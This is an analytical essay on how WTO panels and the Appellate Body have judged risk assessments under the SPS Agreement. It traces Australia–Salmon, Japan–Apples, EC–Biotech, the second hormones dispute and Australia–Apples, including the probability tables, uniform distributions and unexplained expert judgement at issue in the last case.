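> Canadian laboratories tested 4,000 ocean-caught salmon and found silver gill in two. With imports of about a million fish a year, some infected fish will almost certainly arrive. The bacterium lives in the gut and gills, which processors remove, and tests have rarely found it in flesh, so the likelihood that an infected fish still carries an infectious dose is low. Nobody has measured how well the bacterium survives freezing, so we assume that freezing kills none of it. Most households put fish scraps in the rubbish, and few live near a salmon farm or trout stream, so the likelihood that contaminated scraps reach susceptible fish is very low. Overall, the likelihood that a year's imports would establish the disease is very low. It would be moderate if Australia admitted whole fish, and extremely low if it admitted only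 skinless fillets. If the disease did become established, it would probably reach most farms within five years and kill about a tenth of their stock each year.

The shorter passage may be entirely accurate, but it would read the same whether silver gill was likely to arrive next year or unlikely to arrive in a thousand years. The longer one gives a likelihood for each step, with evidence, and then for the whole chain. It separates the arrival of infected fish, which is almost certain, from the establishment of the disease, which is very unlikely. It also compares three measures and evaluates the consequences.

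Both assessors lack the same information about freezing. In the shorter passage, the assessor treats this as a reason to stop, while in the longer one, the assessor makes a cautious assumption and continues, which gives Canada an assumption to challenge. If Canadian scientists later showed that freezing kills nearly all the bacteria, everyone could see which step would change and in which direction.

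The longer passage would still meet the test if different evidence had led the assessor to conclude that the likelihood was high. A country that accepts no risk could rely on the passage as it stands to keep out even fillets. Its weakness is that it never defines "low" or "very low". Wooldridge warned the panel that readers of qualitative assessments may understand such words differently. A careful assessor would define the terms, though the Appellate Body did not require this.

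### The new analysis of 1999

The Dispute Settlement Body adopted the ruling in November 1998, and Australia had to change its rules to comply. A Canadian government backgrounder, *Australia – Measures Affecting Importation of Salmon – Recourse to Article 21.5 by Canada*, records that Australia missed its July 1999 deadline and that Canada asked for permission to retaliate. On 19 July Australia replaced the ban with import conditions.

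The conditions rested on a new import risk analysis, which covered other marine fish as well as salmon. Taylor (2000), in *The WTO Panel Decision on Australia's Salmon Import Guidelines*, cites a companion analysis of live ornamental fish. Australia had a legal reason to look beyond salmon, because the Appellate Body had also found that it discriminated by banning salmon while admitting frozen herring for bait and live ornamental fish, which seemed to carry at least as much risk. The new analysis of salmon was still qualitative, but Australia now assigned levels of likelihood to the diseases it examined in detail and considered which safeguards would reduce the risk to a level it would accept.

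Canada challenged the new conditions too. The original panel reconvened to rule on whether Australia had complied, and it reported in February 2000. It asked whether it could have "reasonable confidence" in the new analysis's evaluation and in the levels of risk Australia had assigned, and it decided that it could. The analysis could have flaws, as long as they were not serious enough to destroy that confidence.

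This standard addresses a problem that the 1998 ruling left open. If assessors may express likelihood in words, a government could write "moderate" beside every disease on a list. Each disease would then have a stated likelihood, but no panel could have reasonable confidence in the labels without evidence and reasoning to support them. The panel does not, however, have to agree with every label or be certain that the assessor is right.

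Australia kept most of its conditions. Ten of the eleven new measures were consistent with the SPS Agreement, according to *Australia – Measures Affecting Importation of Salmon*, a summary by Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT. The exception was a rule that salmon could leave quarantine only in "consumer-ready" form. The panel also ruled against a separate ban by Tasmania, the state with most of the salmon farms. Canada and Australia settled their remaining differences over the consumer-ready rule in May 2000.

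Taylor sees the outcome as evidence that countries can use the Agreement to protect human health, which is a generous reading because the case concerned the health of fish. But the outcome does show that a country can meet the likelihood requirement and still keep strict import rules. Australia lost in 1998 with a report that focused on what was unknown, and largely won in 2000 after it had stated how likely the diseases were.

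### Does the test override a country's chosen level of protection?

Gruszczynski thinks the case law worked properly in the disputes decided by the time he wrote, but that some of its standards would fail in borderline cases. He argues that a country's right to choose its own level of protection is worth little if a panel can reject its measure because the risk is not ascertainable or because nobody can state its likelihood.

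His argument about likelihood rests on his view that a quantitative assessment gives the probability of harm, while a qualitative one shows only that a causal link is possible. A duty to evaluate likelihood would then require numbers, and a country could not act against any disease risk that scientists cannot quantify. He also doubts that an assessor can establish likelihood without showing that the risk reaches some minimum size, so he considers the Appellate Body's position inconsistent.

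This is a misreading, though the Appellate Body encouraged it by writing in the hormones ruling that "probability" implies a threshold. In the salmon case, it expressly said that assessors may describe likelihood qualitatively. Wooldridge had explained to the panel that this means estimating a probability and expressing it as "high", "low" or "negligible". These words are less precise than numbers, but they still indicate how probable something is. The duty to assess probability doesn't imply a minimum probability, because "negligible" is an acceptable answer.

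Gruszczynski's point about ascertainable risk is harder to dismiss. Some dangers that are hypothetical today will turn out to be real, and a country that wants protection from them now cannot get it under Article 5.1, whatever level of protection it has chosen. He doubts that Article 5.7 fills the gap, because it applies when evidence is insufficient, not when scientists are uncertain. He is right that the ascertainability requirement limits what countries can do, but the treaty itself lets them choose their level of protection and also requires them to have scientific evidence. The reply to Scott's objection applies here too, because a country could ban anything if an undemonstrated danger were enough.

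A country with a zero-risk policy might press the objection further by arguing that it should not have to find out whether the chance of disease is one in a billion or one in ten, since it would make the same decision either way.

There are two good replies. First, working through the chain of events may show that a step cannot happen, for instance because the parasite needs a host that does not live in the importing country. The ban then has no risk to prevent. Second, it may show that a milder measure works just as well. If heating kills every parasite in the fish, a country that accepts no risk can admit heated fish, and under Article 5.6 it may have to. Neither reply requires a precise estimate, however, and if every step can happen and no milder measure eliminates the risk, a country that consistently accepts no risk will treat the import the same way whether the probability is one in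 a billion or one in ten.

The estimate of likelihood still matters for judging whether a country treats similar risks consistently. Australia banned salmon while it admitted bait herring and aquarium fish that seemed at least as dangerous. A country that claims to accept no risk from one product usually accepts some from another, and its trading partners can show this only by comparing how likely each product is to bring in disease.

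## 1999 to 2008: qualitative assessments, product-specific evidence and minority science

After *Australia–Salmon*, governments knew they could describe a likelihood in words, but they still disagreed about how specific the description had to be and whose science could support it.

### Japan–Apples (2003): one grade for every route

The WTO panel report *Japan – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples* (2003) dealt with Japan's rules for keeping out fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees. Japan admitted American apples only from orchards in Oregon and Washington that inspectors had checked at least three times a year. An orchard could not export if inspectors found fire blight within a 500-metre buffer zone around it, even if its own trees were healthy. The United States objected that it exported only ripe apples without symptoms, and that such apples had never spread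 the disease.

Japan's risk assessment was a pest risk analysis from 1999. In it, Japan rated likelihood in words, on a scale from A ("extremely high") to D ("extremely low"), and gave fire blight an A. But the A covered every way the bacterium might reach Japan, including nursery stock and cut flowers as well as fruit. Only one paragraph in the chapter that led to the grade dealt specifically with fresh fruit. There, Japan noted that people do not eat all the fruit they buy and that some of the waste ends up outdoors.

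The panel held that this was not specific enough, because the danger differs greatly by route. Nursery stock and budding material (cuttings that growers graft onto other trees) were known to have spread fire blight, but the panel's scientific advisers knew of no case in which ripe apples had.

Some invented figures show what a combined grade can hide. Suppose nursery stock has a 1 in 10 chance of bringing the disease to Japan each year, and apples have a 1 in 1 million chance. If the two routes are independent, the combined chance is:

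1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.000001) = 0.1000009

An assessor could reasonably call that high. But a ban on apples would lower it only from 0.1000009 to 0.1, so the high grade is no reason to restrict apples.

Japan appealed, arguing that the choice between studying a disease and studying a product was a matter of method. The WTO's Appellate Body agreed that countries may choose their method. They may also cover several routes by which a disease could arrive in one document, as long as they "attribute a likelihood" to each. In a footnote, the Appellate Body said that "risk of cancer" has no meaning under the SPS Agreement without a stated cause, such as smoking cigarettes. In the hormones case, it had required studies of residues in meat rather than of hormones in general, and it now required the same specificity about each route.

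A few passages of the 1999 analysis did concern apples. It cited reports of the bacterium in or on the fruit and concluded: "Those reports, therefore, suggest the probability of transmission via fresh apple fruit." It added that a damaged apple might rot and ooze bacteria, and that such fruit "can be the source of transmission after being imported". The panel found that the word "probability", translated from the Japanese text, did not express a degree of likelihood. The analysis had not evaluated how likely an apple was to pick up the bacterium during harvest, how likely a damaged apple was to get into an export shipment, or how likely it was to rot once there. One of the advisers, Dr Hale, pointed out that the analysis also omitted the chance of the bacterium surviving storage and transport and then reaching a suitable plant.

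Japan's 1999 Pest Risk Analysis had also examined only the rules already in force, and only as a package. It concluded that the bacterium could never get in if exporters obeyed them all. Another adviser, Dr Smith, noted that it had not examined whether fewer measures would be enough. The Appellate Body held that an assessor must also consider alternatives, and must not simply set out to justify a decision the government has already made.

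### Remote routes and the word "negligible"

Japan also relied on routes that were improbable but hard to exclude. The panel's advisers called the likelihood that apples would introduce fire blight "negligible". According to Dr Hayward, scientists normally use that word for a likelihood between zero and one in a million. That definition needs a unit. If the likelihood were one in a million per apple, ten million apples would cause about ten outbreaks, whereas one in a million per year would mean almost none.

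One of Japan's remote routes began with a grading mistake or an illegal shipment that let infected apples through. Following the hormones ruling, the panel allowed governments to consider human error and misconduct. It also accepted that bacteria in an infected apple could survive the trip to Japan. But the advisers considered the risk of such errors small or debatable. Japan's only evidence of a failure in American export controls was a shipment to Taiwan that contained codling moth larvae, and the Appellate Body saw no reason to infer from this that infected apples had ever gone to Japan. Japan also had to show that bacteria from a discarded apple were likely to reach a living tree, and experiments that imitated discarded apples had produced no visible contamination. A government may therefore include a remote scenario in its assessment, but it needs evidence for every step.

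The advisers were nevertheless uneasy about Japan removing all its controls "in one step". The United States dismissed this unease as theoretical uncertainty. Japan replied that if the risk was not theoretical, it had to be real. The Appellate Body accepted neither argument. It explained that theoretical uncertainty comes from the inherent limits of scientific method, whereas the advisers were worried about what might happen if Japan dropped its controls and poor-quality apples came in. It treated that worry as separate from the question of whether apples were likely to transmit the disease.

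That separation is not very convincing, because poor-quality apples would matter only if they could transmit the disease. The advisers' worry makes more sense as a conditional estimate, in which the likelihood is negligible if only ripe, healthy apples arrive and higher if nobody checks. The pest definition already requires such an estimate for each possible measure.

The panel also found Japan's rules "clearly disproportionate" to a negligible risk, and concluded that Japan maintained them without sufficient scientific evidence, contrary to Article 2.2. The Appellate Body upheld this finding, which is hard to reconcile with its 1998 statement that a risk need not reach any minimum size. The best explanation is that Japan lost for lack of evidence that an apple could carry disease from an orchard to a tree in Japan, which the panel emphasised. But calling a measure disproportionate means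 comparing it with the size of the risk, and a country that accepts no risk could fairly object to that comparison.

### When evidence is "insufficient"

Japan argued in the alternative that if the evidence did not support its rules, then the evidence was insufficient, and Article 5.7 allowed it to keep the rules provisionally. The Appellate Body held that evidence is insufficient when it does not allow an adequate risk assessment "in quantitative or qualitative terms". For a plant disease, this means that there is not enough evidence to evaluate the likelihood of entry, establishment or spread.

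Japan wanted the article to cover "unresolved uncertainty" as well, meaning doubts that remain after much research. The Appellate Body replied that uncertainty is different from insufficient evidence. Researchers and growers had about 200 years of experience with fire blight, and the advisers had growing confidence in the evidence that apples posed a negligible risk. The remaining questions did not prevent anyone from evaluating how likely apples were to spread the disease. The Appellate Body accepted, however, that a large body of research can be insufficient if it has produced no reliable results.

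This definition makes the Article 5.7 exception narrow. Article 5.1 allows a qualitative assessment, so a government cannot invoke Article 5.7 merely because its scientists cannot quantify the risk. The evidence must be too poor to support even a reasoned judgement that the risk is "low" or "moderate". New Zealand made such judgements about salmon in 1994 despite gaps in its data.

### EC–Biotech (2006): national bans on approved crops

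The definition mattered again when the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged Europe's treatment of genetically modified crops. The WTO's *European Communities – Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006) covers an alleged general freeze on approvals, measures affecting the approval of particular products, and bans by individual European countries. The Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System*, a blog post that favours the complainants, counts nine national bans, including some by Austria, France, Germany and Greece. Greece banned imports of Topas 19/2, a type of oilseed rape.

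According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, Europe argued that it was defending the right to allow genetically modified organisms onto the market only after a careful risk assessment. This argument did not help the countries with bans, because Europe's own regulator had already assessed the banned crops and found them safe enough to approve.

The panel rejected all the national bans. According to InforMEA, a UN database on environmental treaties, the panel found nothing in the record to indicate that there was too little evidence for a risk assessment. It therefore applied Article 5.1 and found that none of the bans rested on a risk assessment as Annex A defines it. Nobody appealed, and the report became binding in November 2006, according to the WTO's one-page summary, *EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*.

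A government could still disagree with the European regulator, but it needed an assessment that supported its view. Imagine that it defends a ban on a herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape with this passage:

> Oilseed rape can cross with wild turnip, so the gene for herbicide tolerance may pass into weeds. Nobody has ruled out long-term effects on farmland.

Like the shorter passage on silver gill, this one states only that harm might occur. Evaluating the likelihood would require working out how often the crop flowers near wild turnip, how often the hybrids are fertile, and whether the gene would spread among weeds that nobody sprays. It would also require a separate estimate for each use. If a country imports the seed only to crush it for oil, the gene can escape only from spilled seed, so an estimate for fields of the crop would be far too high. This work might well support a conclusion that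 the likelihood was moderate, even though the regulator had thought it low.

Europe also invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay action against serious or irreversible damage, and argued that it had become a general principle of international law. The panel declined to decide whether this was so, as the Appellate Body had in the hormones case. In that earlier case, the Appellate Body said panels should remember that responsible governments act prudently when a danger is irreversible, for instance when lives are at stake. But it also held that the principle does not override Articles 5.1 and 5.2. Precaution may be a good reason to accept less risk, and it may affect how a panel views the evidence, but the government must still assess the risk.

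### US–Continued Suspension (2008): potential harm without numbers

Europe put far more work into its second defence of the hormone ban. After its defeat in 1998 it commissioned 17 studies, and its scientific committee on veterinary measures reviewed them in opinions published in 1999, 2000 and 2002. In 2003 it permanently banned meat from cattle treated with oestradiol and provisionally banned meat from cattle treated with the other five hormones. The United States and Canada disputed that Europe now complied and kept their trade sanctions in place, so this time Europe was the complainant. The WTO's appeal report is *United States – Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC – Hormones Dispute* (2008).

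The panel had ruled against the oestradiol ban because it thought the committee had not specifically evaluated whether residues in meat from treated cattle could cause the harm. The Appellate Body agreed that Europe had to make that specific evaluation, but was more lenient about how it could do so. People are exposed to oestrogen from their own bodies and from many foods, so scientists cannot easily measure the effect of one source. The Appellate Body held that Europe had to show only that the extra exposure was one of the factors that might lead to harm, without isolating the contribution of treated meat. Europe also did not have to test the hormone on people, since scientists could extrapolate from laboratory animals.

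The Appellate Body based this flexibility on the phrase "as appropriate to the circumstances" in Article 5.1, which it took to cover "methodological difficulties" posed by a particular substance or risk. This reading was sensible because an effect as small as the one Dr Lucier had estimated would not show up in a count of cancer cases. However, the Appellate Body added that an assessor facing such difficulties must still evaluate whether the substance and the possible harm are connected.

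Europe also complained that the panel had demanded numbers. It argued that a numerical estimate was impossible because its committee believed that oestradiol damages genes and has no safe dose. The Appellate Body confirmed that an assessor need not give numbers or show that the risk reaches a minimum size, but it found that the panel had required neither. The panel had asked its advisers how far the committee had evaluated the "potential occurrence" of harm, and an answer in words would have been enough. But the Appellate Body found it difficult to understand a risk "devoid of any indication of potentiality".

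Dr Guttenplan, one of the advisers, thought Europe had done "a thorough job in identifying the potential for adverse effects" of oestradiol in meat. He also thought that the evidence was weak on whether those effects would occur, and that "little can be inferred" about it. The Appellate Body criticised the panel for not explaining why this reply did not support Europe, which had to evaluate only the *potential* for harm because the case concerned food. A similar reply about a plant disease would have helped the other side, because the definition for such diseases requires an evaluation of likelihood. The Appellate Body expressly noted that it was not dealing with an evaluation of likelihood, so the 2008 ruling does not relax the test from *Australia–Salmon*.

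Europe had also investigated misuse of the hormones, which it had failed to do the first time. Its committee cited experiments in which misplaced implants and wrong doses raised oestradiol in the meat to between two and several hundred times the level in untreated meat. Guttenplan thought harm was unlikely if farmers followed good practice, but that the potential for it "may be significant" if they did not. The Appellate Body held that the panel had made a legal error by setting this evidence aside.

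### Why a panel may not count heads

The panel in the second hormones case had six scientific advisers, who often disagreed. It explained that it had sometimes followed the majority and had otherwise adopted the position that seemed most specific and best supported. The Appellate Body rejected this approach because a panel that picks the best science is carrying out its own assessment instead of reviewing the government's. A government may also rely on a minority of scientists, so a panel cannot decide whether an assessment is lawful by counting the advisers on each side. Three of the advisers had agreed that residues in meat posed no appreciable risk of cancer, but the Appellate Body replied that the advisers and the panel were there to review Europe's assessment, not to decide that question themselves.

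Six advisers are a poor sample of scientific opinion. Two of them, Dr Boisseau and Dr Boobis, had taken part in the work of JECFA, the international committee whose conclusions Europe disputed. The Appellate Body held that the panel had denied Europe due process by relying on these two advisers.

It then set out what a panel should do:

1. Identify the science on which the government relied.
2. Check that this science comes from a qualified and respected source and is rigorous enough to count as legitimate science in its own field.
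3. Check that the reasoning is objective and coherent, so that the evidence sufficiently supports the conclusions.
4. Decide whether the results of the assessment sufficiently warrant the measure.

Later panels also applied the third step to numerical estimates. A view that most scientists think is mistaken can still pass, provided they recognise the work behind it as sound. One disputed issue was whether there is a safe dose of oestradiol. Dr Cogliano, another adviser, said that Europe assumed there was none while the United States and Canada assumed there was one, and that the evidence had proved neither assumption. The Appellate Body thought the panel should have considered whether his statement showed some scientific acceptance of Europe's view.

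Japan's evidence in the apples dispute would probably have failed the second step. Its claim that bacteria live inside ripe apples came essentially from one 1990 study by van der Zwet and colleagues. The study found the bacterium in harvested fruit, but the panel noted that it did not specify how ripe the fruit was or whether it had symptoms. It also seemed to mix experiments from different places and conditions, and later clarifications from its main authors cast more doubt on the claim. These weaknesses would have remained even if more scientists had agreed with Japan.

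A government may rely on a minority scientific opinion, but it must still evaluate likelihood. Suppose nine plant pathologists think a disease is very unlikely to arrive, and a tenth, using a sound published method, rates the likelihood as moderate. The government may adopt the tenth scientist's estimate. But if the tenth says only that the other nine have not ruled out the disease, that opinion does not satisfy the duty, because it contains no estimate of likelihood.

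The second step has a weakness, because whether a minority view counts as respectable depends on the scientists who disagree with it. The Appellate Body partly avoided this problem by asking whether the work is rigorous by the standards of its field, which scientists can judge without accepting the conclusion. That works for toxicology or plant pathology, where researchers broadly agree on what a good study looks like. In a young field with no settled methods, a panel would have much less basis for judging rigor.

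The Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding against the oestradiol ban. It did not decide whether the ban was lawful, because the facts were too contested and the panel's analysis too flawed for it to apply the test to Europe's own assessment. For the other five hormones, the panel had accepted that evidence which was once sufficient can become insufficient, but only if a "critical mass" of new evidence calls the fundamentals of earlier knowledge into question. The Appellate Body considered this too inflexible, so serious new research can reopen a question without first overturning everything scientists had believed.

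### Should scrutiny vary with uncertainty and controversy?

Jacqueline Peel's *Of Apples and Oranges (and Hormones in Beef)* proposes that panels decide how closely to examine a measure based on how uncertain the science is and how controversial the risk is among the public. A panel could be strict about fire blight, where the advisers largely agreed, and more lenient about beef hormones, where scientists disagreed and European consumers objected to the practice itself. This would spare panels from pretending that their advisers can settle a question that remains scientifically open.

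However, public controversy is a poor guide to how likely the harm is. If controversial measures received gentler review, domestic producers would have a reason to stir up controversy. Chang saw this danger in the hormones dispute. The SPS Agreement already lets a government respond to public feeling by choosing a stricter level of protection. In the 2008 ruling, the Appellate Body accepted that this choice may affect what an assessor needs to study, but held that it must not affect how rigorous or objective the assessment is.

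The case for taking account of uncertainty is stronger, but lighter scrutiny is a risky way to do it. An assessor can make a subject look more uncertain by dwelling on what nobody knows, as Australia did in its final report on salmon, and would then face an easier review for having done less. A panel would also have to examine the science closely to decide whether it was uncertain enough to justify lighter scrutiny. It is safer for the assessor to state the uncertainty in the assessment. Where data are poor, the assessor can give a wide range, such as "very low to moderate", and explain which missing facts would narrow it. The panel can then review, as strictly as in any other case, whether the evidence supports a range that wide.

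## 2010 to 2026: numerical estimates and expert judgement under review

In November 2006 Australia's quarantine agency, Biosecurity Australia, published an assessment with a numerical estimate, usually a range to express uncertainty, for each step by which an apple from New Zealand might bring in a disease. New Zealand took the matter to a WTO panel, and Australia lost in 2010, even though the assessment contained nearly everything missing from Australia's 1996 report on salmon.

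Australia banned New Zealand apples in 1921, after fire blight reached Auckland in 1919, and rejected requests to lift the ban in 1986, 1989 and 1995, according to Raja (2010), in *Australian ban on New Zealand apples ruled WTO-illegal*. A fourth request, in 1999, led to an import risk analysis that took almost eight years. Australia then agreed to admit the apples, but on conditions so strict and expensive that New Zealand's government never accepted the procedures for meeting them. New Zealand (2008) told the WTO panel that the market was effectively still closed.

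New Zealand challenged 17 of the conditions and settled one. The rest concerned the fungal disease European canker, fire blight, and the apple leafcurling midge, a fly about two millimetres long whose larvae feed on young leaves. Australia later appealed the panel's findings on fire blight and the midge, but not those on canker.

### Six labels and a matrix

The 2006 analysis was semi-quantitative. The assessors expressed likelihood in numbers and consequences in words, so they needed a way to convert one into the other before they could combine them. The WTO's appeal report, *Australia – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples from New Zealand* (2010), reproduces their table of likelihoods:

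| Label | Description | Probability | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Very likely to occur | 0.7 to 1 | 0.85 |
| Moderate | Occurs with an even probability | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Low | Unlikely to occur | 0.05 to 0.3 | 0.175 |
| Very low | Very unlikely to occur | 0.001 to 0.05 | 0.026 |
| Extremely low | Extremely unlikely to occur | 0.000001 to 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Negligible | Almost certainly would not occur | 0 to 0.000001 | 0.0000005 |

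Marion Wooldridge had warned the salmon panel that readers may understand a word such as "low" differently, and with this table they could look up its meaning.

The assessors also rated the consequences of each pest on a six-step scale, from "negligible" to "extreme". They then read the overall risk from a matrix:

| Likelihood | Negligible consequences | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Extreme |
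|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Negligible | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Extreme |
| Low | Negligible | Negligible | Very low | Low | Moderate | High |
| Very low | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Very low | Low | Moderate |
| Extremely low | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Very low | Low |
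| Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Very low |

Australia described its chosen level of protection as reducing risk "to a very low level, but not to zero". A product whose risk was rated "negligible" or "very low" in the matrix needed no safeguards, but if the rating was "low" or higher, Australia looked for measures to bring the risk down.

Each column therefore implied a maximum yearly likelihood that Australia would tolerate. The maximum was 0.3 for a pest with low consequences, 0.05 for moderate, 0.001 for high and one in a million for extreme. A pest with very low consequences needed no safeguards even if it was certain to arrive. More severe consequences lowered the maximum, but the method still required an estimate of likelihood.

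The matrix is crude, however. "Extremely low" covers likelihoods from one in a million to one in a thousand, while a small change near a boundary can move the result up a grade. A "moderate" likelihood always gives the same result as a "high" one. For the midge, one set of data indicated that 4.1% of imported apples would be infested and another indicated 0.13%. The lower figure reduced the likelihood from "high" to "moderate", but the risk was "low" either way.

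### Fire blight, step by step

The assessors first divided the journey from a New Zealand orchard to Australia into eight steps. Clean apples could pick up the bacterium at some steps, and infested apples could lose it at others, so the assessors worked out ten routes by which an infested apple could arrive. They added the probabilities of these routes and estimated that 3.9% of imported apples would carry the bacterium.

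They then listed five kinds of places where the apples would be handled or used, such as packing houses, shops and households, and four groups of plants that could catch the disease, such as commercial orchards and garden trees. For each of the 20 combinations, they estimated how often the apples would end up close enough to a plant to infect it ("proximity") and how likely the bacterium was to pass from a single apple to the plant ("exposure"). Finally, they estimated for each group of plants how likely the disease was to take hold and spread.

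A computer program combined these estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, many times drawing a random value from each range and calculating the result for a year's imports. The assessors thought Australia would import between 50 and 400 million apples a year, most likely 150 million. For 150 million apples, the yearly probability that fire blight would enter, establish itself and spread ranged from 0.0087 to 0.18, with a median of 0.044, according to Schropp (2012), in *Commentary on the Appellate Body Report in Australia–Apples (DS367)*.

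The median fell just inside "very low", and the top of the range was well into "low". The assessors rated the consequences as "high", mainly because of the damage to plants. A very low likelihood and high consequences gave a "low" risk, one grade above what Australia would accept.

They next tested safeguards with the same method. Taking apples only from symptom-free orchards, disinfecting the fruit, and keeping it in cold storage for six weeks were each insufficient alone. Combining symptom-free orchards with disinfection reduced the risk to "very low", so Australia required both.

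Australia had failed to do this kind of work for salmon. This time, the dispute was about whether the evidence supported the numbers.

### A negligible event that happens every year

The weakest estimate was for exposure. To pass from an apple to a tree, the bacterium would have to survive on discarded fruit and then reach a susceptible part of a plant, perhaps on an insect. The assessors put the probability of this at between zero and one in a million per apple for all 20 combinations. In their own table, they classed that range as "negligible", meaning that the event "would almost certainly not occur".

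But the estimate applied to one apple, and Australia expected 150 million of them. If 3.9% carried the bacterium and every one of those ended up near a susceptible plant, the midpoint of the range would give:

150,000,000 × 0.039 × 0.0000005 ≈ 2.9

The bacterium would therefore reach about three plants a year. This overstates the model's prediction, because many apples would never be near a susceptible plant, and the disease would not take hold every time it reached one. But a chance of one in two million per apple is not negligible when there are millions of infested apples.

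A second example needs no such qualification. The assessors also used the "negligible" range for the chance that a clean apple would pick up the bacterium while workers packed it onto pallets, inspected it and shipped it. In its appeal brief, New Zealand (2010) noted Australia's admission that 72 apples would be contaminated at this rate. About 144 million of the apples would be clean, and a one in two million chance for each gives 72. The panel accepted the assessors' judgement that contamination at this step was negligible, but did not accept the number they had assigned to "negligible".

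The choice of range decided the outcome for fire blight. New Zealand calculated that the model predicted one outbreak for every 3.3 billion apples, or about one every 22 years. If the upper limit for exposure had been one in 100 million instead of one in a million, with everything else unchanged, the model would have predicted one outbreak every 2,220 years. That is a yearly probability of about 0.00045, which is "extremely low" in the table. Combined with high consequences, this probability would have made the risk "very low", and Australia would have had no reason to require safeguards against fire blight.

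The Australian assessors' underlying mistake was about units. They used one table of probability ranges both for the chance that something happens to a single apple and for the chance that it happens in a year. Dr Hayward's definition of "negligible" had already raised a problem with units in Japan's apple dispute. The assessors had copied the ranges from general guidelines drafted in 2001 and did not explain why they suited a product imported by the hundred million.

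Australia replied that any match between words and numbers is arbitrary. Its assessors had chosen the numbers because they were confident that the true value lay within the range, so in its view the panel should have ignored the label and asked whether the number was scientifically defensible. New Zealand answered that a range starting at zero would obviously contain the true value, but objected that it also contained values far too high. The Appellate Body sided with New Zealand. In an assessment that moves between words and numbers, a badly chosen conversion distorts the final risk.

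New Zealand offered the figure of one in 100 million only to show how much depended on an upper limit that the assessors had not justified, and it did not have to prove that the figure was right.

### Why a uniform distribution made it worse

When the assessors could not identify a most likely value, they set the program to treat every value in a range as equally likely. This uniform distribution put nearly all the weight on the highest values in this case, although it sounds neutral.

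Nine-tenths of the range from zero to one in a million lies above one in ten million. Dr Sgrillo, one of the panel's seven scientific advisers, pointed out that the program therefore drew a value from that part nine times out of ten. It drew a value below one in 100 million only one time in a hundred. The average was always half of the upper limit, so an upper limit ten times too high made the average ten times too high.

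If the assessors had given equal weight to each tenfold step between one in ten billion and one in a million, the average would have been about one in nine million instead of one in two million, and half of the draws would have been below one in 100 million. That distribution would still have been a judgement, but it would have reflected the assessors' uncertainty better, because uncertainty about a probability this small is usually uncertainty about its order of magnitude.

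Dr Schrader, another adviser, called the uniform distribution the "least realistic" of the three the assessors used, though useful when there is too little information to identify a most likely value. The panel objected to its use for events that were supposed to be almost impossible, since the values should then cluster near zero. It found, in words Raja quotes, that the range and the distribution together turned "the remotest of possibilities" into events that happen "with some frequency". These two flaws were enough to make the assessment unlawful. The panel rejected New Zealand's further complaint that Australia had exaggerated the volume of trade.

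### Expert judgement has to leave a trail

Many of the ranges came from what Australia called expert judgement, which Australia said its assessors used where evidence was limited or the biology was naturally very variable. The panel accepted that assessors may do this, but found two faults in how Australia had done it.

First, the assessors had sometimes relied on their own judgement where evidence was available, without explaining why. They estimated, for example, that the fire blight bacterium would be present in every orchard that supplied apples. The blog post *Australia to Appeal the Apples Panel Report* (2010) reproduces the passage in which the panel found that the scientific sources they cited did not support this estimate. The panel reached the same conclusion about three of the other seven steps in the apples' journey to Australia.

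Assessors may make cautious assumptions. In the imaginary assessment of silver gill, the assessor assumed that freezing kills none of the bacteria and disclosed that nobody had measured this. An extreme assumption is harder to defend when data contradict it. Overestimates also multiply along a chain of steps. If an assessor overstates the probability of each of five steps by a factor of three, the final probability is 243 times too high.

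The panel found a similar tendency in the assessment of consequences. According to New Zealand, the assessors expected Australia to lose 50% of its pears and 20% of its apples to fire blight. Dr Sgrillo compared this with real outbreaks, in which New Zealand lost an estimated 2.8% of its production in 1998 and Michigan lost 10.8% in 2000. Two other advisers had nevertheless said that the consequences could be "high". The panel found that Australia's evidence did not adequately support its evaluation, but did not decide which rating was correct.

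Second, the assessors had not shown how they got from the evidence to the numbers. They discussed the biology at length and then gave a probability with little explanation, so nobody outside the team could tell why they had chosen one range over another.

New Zealand gave reasons for wanting the team to explain its estimates. One member owned and managed an apple business in Australia and had chaired an industry group that opposed the imports, and the team worked by consensus. An Australian Senate committee had recommended including someone from the industry. These facts make an unexplained estimate difficult to trust, though they don't prove that the estimates were biased.

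On appeal, Australia argued that a panel should ask only whether each judgement fell within a range the scientific community could consider legitimate. It pointed out that Article 5.1 requires an assessment "as appropriate to the circumstances". It also argued that the international standards for plant health require assessors to identify where they have used expert judgement, but not to explain how they reached it.

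The Appellate Body rejected all three arguments. Scientific legitimacy is the test for the evidence assessors rely on. Expert judgement is part of their reasoning, so a panel must ask whether it is objective and coherent, under the test from the second hormones case. The words "as appropriate to the circumstances" allow for practical difficulties but do not excuse an assessor from using the available evidence. The international standards also call for documentation of the whole process, including the reasons for a judgement.

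The Appellate Body also thought that Australia's choice of a partly numerical method suggested some confidence in the evidence. Having calculated a probability, Australia could not easily claim that it knew too little to explain it. If the evidence had been too poor for an assessment, Australia could have adopted provisional measures and tried to rely on Article 5.7.

None of this rules out numbers that come from specialists. An acceptable explanation of the exposure estimate might have read like this invented passage:

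> Nobody has observed the bacterium passing from a discarded apple to a tree. We asked six fire blight specialists, separately, how likely this is for one infested apple near a host plant. Their estimates ranged from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 100 million. The highest came from a specialist who thinks insects visit rotting fruit more often than trapping studies suggest. We used the whole range and gave each tenfold step equal weight. Even if all 5.85 million infested apples ended up near a host, we would expect between one and two transfers a century, which is consistent with the lack of recorded cases.

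These estimates could be wrong, but New Zealand could challenge the specialist's view of insects or the weighting, and a panel could see the basis for the estimate. The last sentence also includes the check on volume that the real assessment lacked.

### Are some judgements beyond review?

Schropp, an economist at a law firm, argues that panels should not review an assessor's partly subjective decisions, because a panel's own view would be no less subjective. In economists' strict sense, "risk" means that the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known. Assessors often lack one or both, so they have to fill the gaps with judgement calls and trade-offs.

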